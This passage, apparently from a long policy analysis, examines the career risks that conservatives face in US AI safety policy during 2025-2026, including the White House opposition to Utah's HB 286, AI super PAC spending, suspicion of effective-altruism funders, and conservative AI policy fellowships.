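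Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, a party credential that might have protected him. He resigned in July after three months, the third AI testing chief to leave in about a year. There is no sign that he left over a position on AI risk. In November the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had recently gained an informal line of control over the center, whose officials were reporting to a White House office.

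For a young researcher, much of the risk of working at the center is therefore ordinary instability. Someone who spent this year there could have worked under three directors and have no publications to show the next employer. But the center has Republican defenders. In June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote a letter praising its "informed experts" and calling for more of their research, and sent copies to Wiles and the commerce secretary (Budd 2026).

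The administration has also removed AI specialists whose work had little to do with severe risks. Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025) quotes an account that the new administration quickly pushed out most of the experts who had used AI to shorten Social Security waits and simplify tax filing. They may have lost their jobs simply because Biden's officials had hired them. A conservative who joins the government under a Democrat runs the same risk, whatever they work on.

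### The White House memo to Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from the suburbs of Salt Lake City, once managed a team at Google that helped companies adopt its early AI model. He came away believing that the industry cared more about profit than about "doing right for the human race". His Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, HB 286, would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child protection plans. It would also have protected employees who report safety concerns. A Utah House committee passed it unanimously.

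On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah senate. The office declared the administration "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", and the bill quickly died. Before sending the memo, officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing any changes that would satisfy them, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

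Trump wants preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws. Late in 2025 he signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds over new AI regulation. The White House argues that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) reports that AI bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri stalled because the administration resisted them.

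The memo was so short that it could hardly have changed anyone's mind about the bill's merits. If Republican state senators dropped the bill because of it, they were deferring to the president or were afraid of him. The unanimous vote was in the other chamber, so some senators may have opposed the bill anyway. Senator Daniel McCay told AP that the bill would have "driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" and that he was very skeptical of anyone trying to "scare society into regulations".

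### Fiefia's primary

McCay was also the incumbent Fiefia was challenging, and Fiefia beat him in the Republican primary on June 23. The State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026) lists the result as 69.5 to 30.5 percent, nearly the same margin by which Inglis had lost in 2010.

| Republican primary | Incumbent | Incumbent's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Senate, District 18 | Daniel McCay | 30.5% | Lost to Fiefia |
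| State Senate, District 7 | Stuart Adams | 34.1% | Lost to Stephanie Hollist in a three-way race |
| US House, District 2 | Blake Moore | 56.7% | Won |
| US House, District 3 | Celeste Maloy | 65.7% | Won |

McCay had other explanations for his defeat. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), he blamed gas and grocery prices, which had made voters angry with incumbents. He also mentioned his bill for about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, which did nothing for his suburban district. Spencer Stokes, a veteran lobbyist, thought McCay had lost a bloc of conservatives by pushing to change the state flag.

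Adams, the president of the state senate, had helped approve a huge and unpopular data center. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) emphasizes that dispute. Two-thirds of Republican voters in Adams's district chose someone else, nearly as large a share as in McCay's, although none of Adams's opponents had defied a White House memo. This suggests that anger at the legislature accounts for much of Fiefia's margin. The two members of Congress won, so voters were not rejecting every incumbent.

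Fiefia won by 3,950 votes. AI could have decided the race only if at least 1,976 of his voters, or 28 percent, backed him because of it and would otherwise have voted for McCay. No published poll shows whether they did. Fiefia told the Tribune that he won by listening, and that the issues he heard about most were affordability, growth and protecting children online.

The primary is better evidence that his stand on AI did not seriously harm him. He would still have won if more than a quarter of his voters had deserted him over it. He had also made his disagreement with Trump easy to forgive by telling a gathering of Republican activists that he agreed with much of what Trump says on taxes, and by presenting his defiance as a defense of states' rights.

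In November Fiefia beat a Democrat by about 55 to 45 percent in the preliminary count, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. Utah Republican legislative candidates ran a median of 17 points behind the party's usual vote, according to *How the 'blue tsunami' swept through Utah's legislative map* (Schott 2026). Cullimore, who had received the White House memo, lost by 13 points despite having more than 150 times as much cash as his opponent. The swing was similar in most districts whoever was running, so neither result is much evidence of how AI affected the vote.

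Inglis lost both his bill and his career, while Fiefia lost only his bill. But voters heard mainly about Fiefia's aim of protecting children, and as McCay pointed out, his bill's provisions on the risks of advanced models went further than that. A Republican who campaigned only on preventing an AI catastrophe would bring the same voters a less familiar message.

### Money from the industry

Elected members also have to think about the AI industry's campaign money. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that in August 2025 a group including Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to two new super PACs. By June 2026 one super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In 2010 the five biggest conservative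 and pro-industry groups together spent about $100 million on Republican candidates, not adjusted for inflation.

Leading the Future's best-known target was a Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and then ran for Congress. A pro-AI committee had spent $2.3 million against him by April, and Bores said the companies wanted to make an example of him. He lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had cosponsored the same law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began, though Calvin wants more regulation and so had an interest in making that argument.

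If the money was meant to remove a supporter of AI regulation from Congress, it failed, because Lasher supports regulation too. It may still have frightened other candidates, as Americans for Prosperity tried to frighten Republicans over climate. A state legislator who sees millions of dollars go into one race may decide to sponsor a bill on something else, and nobody will record that decision. Fiefia made the money a campaign issue by attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" donors.

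Axios concluded from the June results that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". That is a reasonable reading, but Bores and Fiefia are only two candidates, and both had chosen to take the risk.

### Suspicion of the field's funders

For congressional aides and think-tank researchers, questions about who paid for their training are a bigger risk than a super PAC. Much of the early money for AI risk work came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good. One of the main funders, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gets most of its money from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz once announced that he was giving $20 million to help defeat Trump.

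The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows how such connections look to conservatives. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined Biden's White House in 2021. He recruited Benjamin Buchanan from the center under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

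Buchanan is thus linked to Anthropic indirectly, through a think tank, a foundation and an investor. If such links were grounds for suspicion, a large part of the field would be suspect. The Examiner concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

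Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had made the accusation two years earlier. In 2024 letters to federal agencies, he wrote of "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows in government were serving their organizations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. The complaint has some basis, since a small group of donors with shared beliefs did pay for many of the people who advised the government on AI. Democrats say much the same about the Koch brothers and climate policy. But Cruz didn't distinguish between the people who took the money. A conservative who accepted a fellowship from the same source, perhaps because hardly anyone else offered one, could have to explain it in every later interview with a Republican office.

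republicEn had the same difficulty with its environmental donors. Inglis, however, had six terms in Congress to point to when critics called him a front for the left. A 23-year-old applicant may have only the fellowship.

### How few conservatives are in the field

Moss and Sleegers' report on the 2024 EA Survey has the best figures on the politics of the effective altruism movement. Of the survey's 2,078 respondents, about 70 percent placed themselves on the left or center left, 12 percent in the center and 4.5 percent on the right or center right. Another 7 percent called themselves libertarians.

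AE Studio, a company that researches how to keep AI systems under control, found even fewer conservatives that year. Its *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) reports that over 98 percent of the effective altruists and researchers it surveyed identified as something other than conservative. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports about 375 respondents, so at most about seven identified as conservative.

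Neither survey covers AI policy staff specifically. Many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, and many people in AI policy have no connection to effective altruism. AE Studio surveyed technical researchers rather than the aides who draft bills in Washington. The share of conservatives in AI policy jobs could well be higher, particularly in Republican offices, but nobody seems to have measured it.

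A skew this large can hurt the few conservatives in the field even if nobody is prejudiced against them. Suppose a group of 1,000 people matches the EA Survey, so 45 of them lean right. If half of those 45 apply to a Republican office, and one in 20 of the others do, the office gets about 23 applications from the right and 48 from everyone else. An employer who knows only that an applicant comes from this group will guess that the applicant does not lean right, and will be correct two times out of three. Some of the 48 would be libertarians, whom many Republican offices would welcome, but employers would still tend to misjudge the conservatives because of the other people in the field.

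Conservatives who work on AI risk can also benefit from being scarce. AE Studio's staff spent months talking to Republican lawmakers and senior aides, and found them receptive to warnings about AI from visitors who came across as "authentically in-group". The staff concluded that the field needed "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". AE Studio was also promoting its own kind of research in those meetings, so its report of success deserves some caution. But if the report is even partly right, a conservative who knows the subject has skills that few other applicants can offer.

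Hardly any conservatives have said publicly that they lost a job or an offer because they worked on AI risk. Suspicion of the field is well documented, but harm to particular conservative aides and researchers is not. Few would gain from speaking up, since a complaint in the press would also put off the next employer. One would expect this silence if the penalty were common, but equally if there were few conservatives to penalize.

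### Deterrence, disagreement and discomfort

Many conservatives stay out of AI risk policy because they think it is mistaken. They doubt that officials understand the technology well enough to regulate it, or, like Cruz, they expect regulation to protect big companies from small ones. Others worry more about losing to China than about losing control of an AI system. Think tanks could not recruit these people by offering higher pay and job security, because they are not staying out for fear of hurting their careers.

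Others may agree with the movement's aims but dislike the people in it. A political imbalance of this size would raise suspicions of discrimination if it concerned race or sex, and some conservatives in the movement suspect discrimination here. The EA Survey weakly suggests that people on the right are more likely to leave. Moss and Sleegers searched the 2024 data for people who had answered in 2022. They could not find 67 of the 79 respondents on the right or center right (85 percent), compared with 75 percent of those on the left or center left. If the rates had been the same, about 59 of the 79 would have been missing, a difference of eight people. Some of the missing respondents may have used another email address.

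Votes are poor evidence of whether legislators acted from fear or conviction. In 2025 the House passed a version of Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and several other Republicans opposed the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senator Ted Cruz had been fighting for the moratorium until that night, so the 99 must have included senators who wanted it but saw that it had lost.

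Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee came under pressure that night after moving toward the industry's position. She had negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others contacted her office in outrage, and she then cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. A conservative who argues for light regulation of AI can therefore also face pressure from parts of the right.

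### Where Republicans stand in late 2026

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published this year, divides conservatives into three camps. The skeptics tend to be religious or populist, and worry about workers, children and the power of a few companies. They include Hawley, Bannon and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The optimists want AI developed as fast as possible, and include the investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. The third camp, which includes most elected Republicans, favors business in general, knows little about AI and usually sides with the optimists, though its members will make small concessions.

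The magazine describes the optimists as the smallest camp but places them at the "commanding heights" of the administration. Their position has weakened a little since Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI czar early this year, though he still advises from outside and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council has continued to press for preemption. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that in September Trump was largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with Congress and with AI industry leaders.

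The split gives conservatives who work on AI risk policy a choice of patrons. An aide who wants safety rules for advanced models would be a poor fit for an optimist but could be a good one for Hawley. Some employers serve all three camps. The American Conservative says the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that is broadly hopeful about AI, has influence in Washington because it can speak to the concerns of each.

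AI skeptics mostly propose limits on children's use of chatbots and on data center construction, so their main concerns differ from those of AI risk policy. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates caution, divides the skeptics' worries into acute harms and long-term or existential threats. Most state bills address the acute harms. A researcher who studies whether an AI system could escape human control would have allies among the skeptics, but they might be more interested in research on chatbots and teenagers.

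Religion may connect the two concerns better than policy does. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals object to creating something that would supersede human beings. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called trying to build it "among the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. This objection applies to superhuman AI whether or not it harms a child. It also leads more naturally to a ban than to the testing and disclosure rules that most people in AI risk policy work on.

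### What Republican voters tell pollsters

Republican voters seem less eager than Democrats for new AI rules, but most want some. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, about six in ten Republicans and nine in ten Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The Pew Research Center reported in November 2025 that the parties had become equally concerned about AI in daily life but still differed on regulation.

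The climate polls are a reason to be careful with these numbers. Respondents can say government should do more without giving anything up, just as Republicans could when they told the Climate Leadership Council that they liked its import fee. The poll also doesn't show how AI ranks against prices or immigration, or whether Republican primary voters agree with the other respondents. AP reported that when Fiefia met a dozen Republican activists in April, he wanted to start with AI, but the conversation also covered water supplies, immigrant fraud and chemtrails. "I know it sounds like 'Doug, this is all you talk about,'" he told them, though they did ask him several questions about technology.

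Even so, conservatives who work on AI risk are in a better position than Inglis was, because he faced an attentive minority of Republican voters who strongly opposed climate action. No comparable bloc of Republican primary voters has yet formed against AI safety rules. Opposition has come mainly from the White House, companies and investors, while many of the party's most committed activists support the rules.

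### A penalty from above

This difference changes whose careers are most at risk. Primary voters can remove a member of Congress, but they are unlikely to know who advises the member on technology. A White House official can easily end an appointee's career in government, but can do little to a state legislator whose voters like him. Elected members were more exposed than their staff in climate policy, but in AI policy the most exposed may be appointees and the researchers who hope to become appointees. That is worse for most of the people considering the field.

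A penalty from the executive branch can also disappear faster than one from voters. Republican voters took years to turn against climate policy, and most still oppose it, whereas the administration's dealings with Anthropic improved in one respect within about two months of Burns's removal. Appointments end with a presidency in any case. A student who starts a degree now may well look for a first job under a new president who has different enemies.

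Trump could still make primaries dangerous for Republicans who regulate AI by endorsing their challengers. Mark Sanford's primary defeat in 2018 shows how damaging such an endorsement can be. AI regulation could also become a partisan issue, as climate policy did between 2007 and 2009.

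## How organizations lower the risk for conservatives in AI policy

Since 2025, several organizations, some conservative and some with roots in the AI safety movement, have tried to reduce the milder career risks that conservatives face in AI policy. An interviewer may wonder who paid for a fellowship, for example, or a think tank may not want its name on a report about AI catastrophes. Most of the risks are of this kind. Collin Burns's case was more serious, and no outside group could have kept him at CAISI, because the people who reportedly wanted him gone ran the government.

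### Training under a conservative name

Republicans distrust much of the money behind AI policy training, so the simplest remedy is for an organization they already trust to sponsor it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the think tank that tries to speak to all three Republican camps on AI, ran its first course for conservative policy staff over six weeks in the summer of 2025, ending in July.

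The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* now lasts eight weeks and offered 20 places for the summer of 2026. Fellows spent two to four hours a week on the program, plus a weekend retreat. They met over lunches and dinners in Washington and wrote a two-page memo with a mentor's help. They could take a $1,500 stipend if their employers' ethics rules allowed it.

A course that short can't make anyone an expert, but it helps protect fellows because they keep their jobs and lose only a few evenings if they decide that AI policy is a mistake. They are also less open to Ted Cruz's complaint about fellows who serve their funders, since the senator or agency they already work for still pays them.

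FAI lists 38 alumni from its first two cohorts, 18 from the summer of 2025 and 20 from the following winter. Fifteen work in Congress, 11 at think tanks and advocacy groups, 6 in federal agencies or the White House, and 6 elsewhere. Three work for the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and one works for Josh Hawley.

The fellowship mostly recruits people who already have jobs, and FAI does not say who moved to a better one afterward, so the fellowship may not have led to these jobs. But FAI publishes fellows' names alongside their employers, and a legislative assistant who thought the association could hurt their career would presumably have asked to be left off. Studying AI with FAI therefore seems to carry little stigma in Republican offices. It is harder to tell whether this is also true of work on severe risks, because the course also covers energy, jobs and competition with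 China, and its "Safety & Family" session is about children.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) renamed its fellowship the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for the winter 2027 cohort. The program is still for conservatives, but removing the word from the title may help alumni who later apply to less partisan employers. Some may need to, because a party that loses its majority also loses committee jobs, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November. FAI's advertised speakers include Alexei Bulazel, the National Security Council's senior director for cyber issues. An aide who meets him over dinner gains an acquaintance in the White House, where the worst penalties have come from.

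FAI does not name a funder in either description of the fellowship. Stipends for 20 people total only $30,000, so the program doesn't have to depend on one rich donor. Still, a fellow who is asked in an interview who funded the program can say only that FAI paid.

The R Street Institute, another right-of-center think tank, protects its students differently. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which ran for the second time this summer, consisted of six Thursday evenings near the Capitol for House and Senate staff of either party. R Street presents AI through a "market-oriented lens" and keeps the discussions off the record, so a Republican aide can ask whether an AI system might escape human control without the question being reported. R Street's announcement doesn't give the cohort size, the funder or participants' later jobs, so there is no way to judge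 whether the fellowship changed anyone's career.

### Placement

Aides who finish a course still need to find a job. MATS, a research program that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, has a stream led by Samuel Hammond, who directs FAI's work on AI. One of the seven example projects listed in MATS's *FAI AI Team* is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". Through this project, an AI safety program is offering a trainee's time to help a conservative think tank get conservatives hired.

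Speed matters because government openings come and go quickly. Each change of director at CAISI, for example, was a chance for anyone who had a list of acceptable names ready. MATS reports no results from the project, and perhaps nobody has chosen it yet.

A recommendation from FAI would also help a Republican office identify applicants from the right, which a good résumé can't do. In the earlier example, the office could not distinguish 23 such applicants from 48 others. If FAI recommended 15 of the 23 and 2 of the 48, an office that interviewed only those 17 would find that 88 percent were from the right, compared with 32 percent of all 71 applicants.

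### Conservative arguments and the people who make them

Shortly after the 2024 election, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that many Republicans had turned against AI safety because they took it for a progressive cultural cause. He wrote that they were "not wholly wrong". The Biden administration's guidance on AI risk had told developers to consult environmental groups, among many others, and to weigh equity and the planet before releasing a product. Ball thought Republicans might well support technical research on catastrophic risks if it came without those social and environmental goals. ACC's approach to climate is similar in that it lets conservatives accept the problem without accepting the other side's program.

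Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI appeals to fears conservatives already have. In Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, he argued that companies that censored conservatives on social media should not get a "blank check" to build advanced AI. He added that the technology could help the government spy on citizens and help an enemy make a biological weapon. He also named allies, including Hawley, Ron DeSantis, Senator Ron Johnson, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson. The names may reassure a nervous aide more than the arguments do, because it is hard to call someone a leftist for agreeing with these conservatives.

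*Making a conservative case for alignment* describes private meetings in which AE Studio's staff first explained how little anyone understands about the inner workings of AI models, then raised weak security at the leading laboratories and Chinese theft of their secrets. The staff held back their own proposals until their listeners understood the problem. Republicans then suggested measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute (now CAISI) and a role for the Pentagon. Both measures involve spending money, and neither restricts companies. Similarly, in the climate experiments, conservative speakers changed beliefs more easily than they changed support for regulation.

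In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, called for governments to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere and for the public to treat its developers as evil. He was speaking at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, many of them administration staff. He said superintelligent AI would ruin humanity's chances of survival, as well as education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of his time on the last four because, he said, people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. The full text is in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

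Some advocates have told conservatives that AI can be made safe without slowing it down, while others have told them that AI development has to stop. An aide could make the first argument in almost any Republican office, but the second in only a few.

The evidence that any of this works comes from the people doing it. AE Studio reports moments when lawmakers suddenly saw the danger, and Miller reports good questions and interviews with conservative media. Neither checked whether anyone later changed a vote or hired anyone. An appeal that wins over an audience can also make some careers riskier. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on Miller's post, objected that the talk demonized much of the AI safety community and would lead sympathetic listeners to dismiss the people who know most about the subject. Miller replied that stigma is the main power opponents of AI have, and that technical safety work often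 just makes the companies look responsible. A conservative who once worked on safety at Anthropic or OpenAI would be among those he wants to stigmatize. If the party took his advice, people like Burns would face opposition from its AI skeptics as well as from the White House.

### Two letters

In March 2026, after a White House memo had helped kill Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump. They were "deeply concerned" about officials who pressed legislators to drop AI bills and called state AI laws "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. The White House had spent two weeks on Fiefia, and spending as long on each of the 50, one at a time, would take almost two years.

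But a joint letter does not guarantee that a bill will pass, because a few leaders decide which bills get a vote. In the week of the letter, the Florida senate passed an AI bill that DeSantis supported, but the speaker of the state house, Daniel Perez, said he would not bring it up because he shared the White House's view. The letter's fifty signatures could not make him hold a vote. The signers are also little more than 1 percent of the country's Republican state legislators, and signing did not necessarily mean defying the White House. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting his own bill to deny AI legal personhood and planned to ask the White House for its views once the bill was ready.

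The letter may have helped its signers in a smaller way. A state legislator who had read about Fiefia could now find 50 colleagues who publicly agreed with him, and nobody has reported that any of them suffered for signing.

The second letter came in May from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser. Humans First, a conservative group led by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized it. The signers wanted the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release, and they compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. Axios reported that even the administration officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval, so the signers were asking for more than the president's own staff would.

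The signers of the letter calling for government testing of AI systems could take that risk because their jobs didn't depend on Trump. About three dozen of the 61 were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Others ran activist groups or, in Bannon's case, a podcast. The letter gave cover to people with more to lose, who can now quote Bannon when they propose a testing requirement, but it doesn't show that they feel safe enough to sign such a letter themselves.

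It did not move the president at first. Fortune (2026) reported that tech billionaires persuaded Trump that same week to back off an executive order on AI. In a poll published that week by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk from AI, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, but as with the climate polls, respondents risked nothing by agreeing.

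Think-tank researchers have a coalition of their own. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported the March launch of the Alliance for a Better Future. Nine organizations sit on its policy council, including the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and it planned to spend at least $10 million this year, according to Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*. A researcher at one of the nine who writes in favor of AI rules is following the employer's line, and so takes very little career risk. But the coalition grew out of fights over children's safety online, so it gives less protection to someone who writes about losing control of AI systems.

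### Campaign money for Republican allies

Members of Congress worry instead about the AI industry's super PACs, and AI safety advocates have responded by forming their own. Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, created Public First to support candidates who want safeguards on new AI models (Deseret News, 2026). Stewart runs its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson promises that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". republicEn could not have made Carlos Curbelo the same promise, because it could not spend money on elections.

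The table compares the two networks using figures from Axios, CNBC and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
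| Money raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Candidates backed in primaries, by July 2026 | 25 won, 1 lost, 2 were still waiting | All but one had won |

Safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million for pro-industry ones, according to Fortune (2026). But little of the safety money went to Republicans. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) puts the committee's total spending at $7.88 million by December 1. Public First spent about twice that on one Democrat, Alex Bores, who lost his primary. In Texas, which held several of the first Republican contests, American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related spending on congressional races through mid-March, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

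Defending Our Values spent between $759,000 and $1.5 million on each of seven Republicans and $262,625 on an eighth, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. It spent $838,000 opposing two others. Much of the money went into primaries, which Republicans have feared since Inglis lost. The committee was also careful about which positions it rewarded. Its first ads praised Ricketts for wanting to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, as Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported, and that position was unlikely to lose him votes in a Republican primary.

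Its candidates did well in primaries, but probably not because of the money. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who received almost $1 million in support, won her primary by 31 points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) describes how industry super PACs back near-certain winners partly to improve their win rates, and a safety group has the same incentive.

The November results were much worse. Rhett Marques, whom Defending Our Values had helped win his primary, lost an Alabama district that the state had redrawn to favor Republicans. Ricketts won. The Alliance for a Better Future spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine and Iowa, and all three lost. Darline Graham also lost in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent at least $4 million on her. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, in which most of the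 Republicans backed by either side lost. Because the whole country swung against the party, these results can't show whether supporting safeguards helped or hurt.

They also cannot show whether the money would protect a Republican who came under attack, because there were almost no such attacks. As of July, Bores was the only candidate CNBC named as a target of Leading the Future. The group backed many Republicans in primaries, including three in Georgia, Montana and Iowa to whom it pledged $1.5 million in April, according to Fox News. That support could disadvantage an opponent who favored regulation, but it is very different from targeting a candidate directly, as the group did with Bores. Public First's money may have deterred the group from attacking Republicans, but more likely few of them had taken a stand worth punishing.

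The industry's threat has weakened somewhat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to White, the cryptocurrency super PACs that inspired the AI ones depend on frightening legislators for their influence, but this November Sherrod Brown of Ohio won a Senate seat despite more than $64 million in crypto spending on the race. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million for the next cycle, while Defending Our Values had $632,871 at the end of September.

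Campaign money also protects candidates, who seem to need protection least. The clearest penalties in AI policy so far have affected an appointee and a bill, and super PAC spending cannot get an appointee a second chance. The $1.49 million that Defending Our Values spent on Carlos De La Cruz, a House candidate in Texas, would have paid FAI's stipend to nearly 1,000 fellows. Aides gain indirectly if a member who feels safe hires someone to work on AI, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

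### When the funder becomes the story

Humans First began as a group for both left and right. In March 2026, dozens of people met in a New York church hall. One of Bannon's associates represented Trump's supporters, and the organizers included an early leader of the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later, the group announced that it had become an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced it to a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy. The story appeared the same day as news of the letter to Trump.

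Moskovitz's past donations to the Center for AI Safety gave critics an easy explanation for the letter. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said that someone had changed "the wrapper on a product". The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, had already accused effective altruists of hiring half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, that Humans First was independent by the time she joined, and that she had never taken his money or met him.

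The Examiner did not contradict her, and she would be an unlikely front for others, since she helped organize the rally for Trump at the White House on January 6, 2021. But a group can give up a donor more easily than it can change who founded it. A conservative group provides political cover only until a reporter looks up its funding, and reporters who cover AI policy do look. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also reported that a Future of Life Institute staff member signed the letter.

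The president of the Bull Moose Project is an alumnus of FAI's fellowship, so one of the movement's sharpest Republican critics seems to have had no objection to learning about AI from a conservative think tank. This is a single case, but it supports the idea that critics distrust the sponsor more than the subject.

Defending Our Values is more exposed to this objection. About 98 percent of the money it had raised by September came from Public First's organizations. The main one, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million and was blacklisted by the Pentagon this year. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* contrasts this secrecy with Leading the Future, whose super PAC discloses all its donors (though Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit that does not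 have to). Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would benefit the company. A Republican who accepts the group's help is also tied to the rest of the network, which spent $600,000 this fall against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost.

No Republican appears to have lost a primary over this money, so the danger may be greater for staff, who have to answer a boss's questions, than for candidates. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thinks that if only a few organizations fund AI safety, opponents can describe them as one cluster and campaign against it. He would like each political camp to have its own groups and donors, because a candidate on the right may listen to a donor who worries about AI, "but not if that donor had their roots in the Democratic establishment". In *The Flood*, Leicht suggests that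 employees of AI companies who expect to become rich when their employers go public could fund these groups. Conservatives would then still depend on money from the AI industry, but at least it would come from people who share their politics.

Leicht also describes a penalty from the safety side. This year Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI, with more money for CAISI. In exchange, the bill would override many state laws. Leading safety groups rejected it, and one with ties to Public First ran ads against Trahan. It is reasonable to object that the states may go on to pass something better. But most Republican leaders would ask for preemption in return for any federal safety law, and a conservative who tries to negotiate one now knows that safety groups may campaign against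 them for it.

### Sincerity and a separate track

An argument made for conservatives can sound like a trick, particularly if the same people make a different one to Democrats. AE Studio warned others against "feigning allegiance" for this reason. Its own post might still give that impression to a Senate aide who had enjoyed meeting with the group, because it describes to a mostly left-leaning online forum which "frames" had been working on Republicans.

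Tailoring an argument to an audience is ordinary politics, though, and is dishonest only when the speaker doesn't believe the argument. A fair test is whether the speaker will repeat it to people who will dislike it. Miller passes, since he posted his talk, including its attack on the rationalist movement, on LessWrong, the rationalists' own website. Kremer says she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, a concern she doesn't need to tailor for conservatives. Advocates from the left who have learned a few lines about China are the most likely to fail. The conservative colleague who introduced them then has to keep working with the people they misled.

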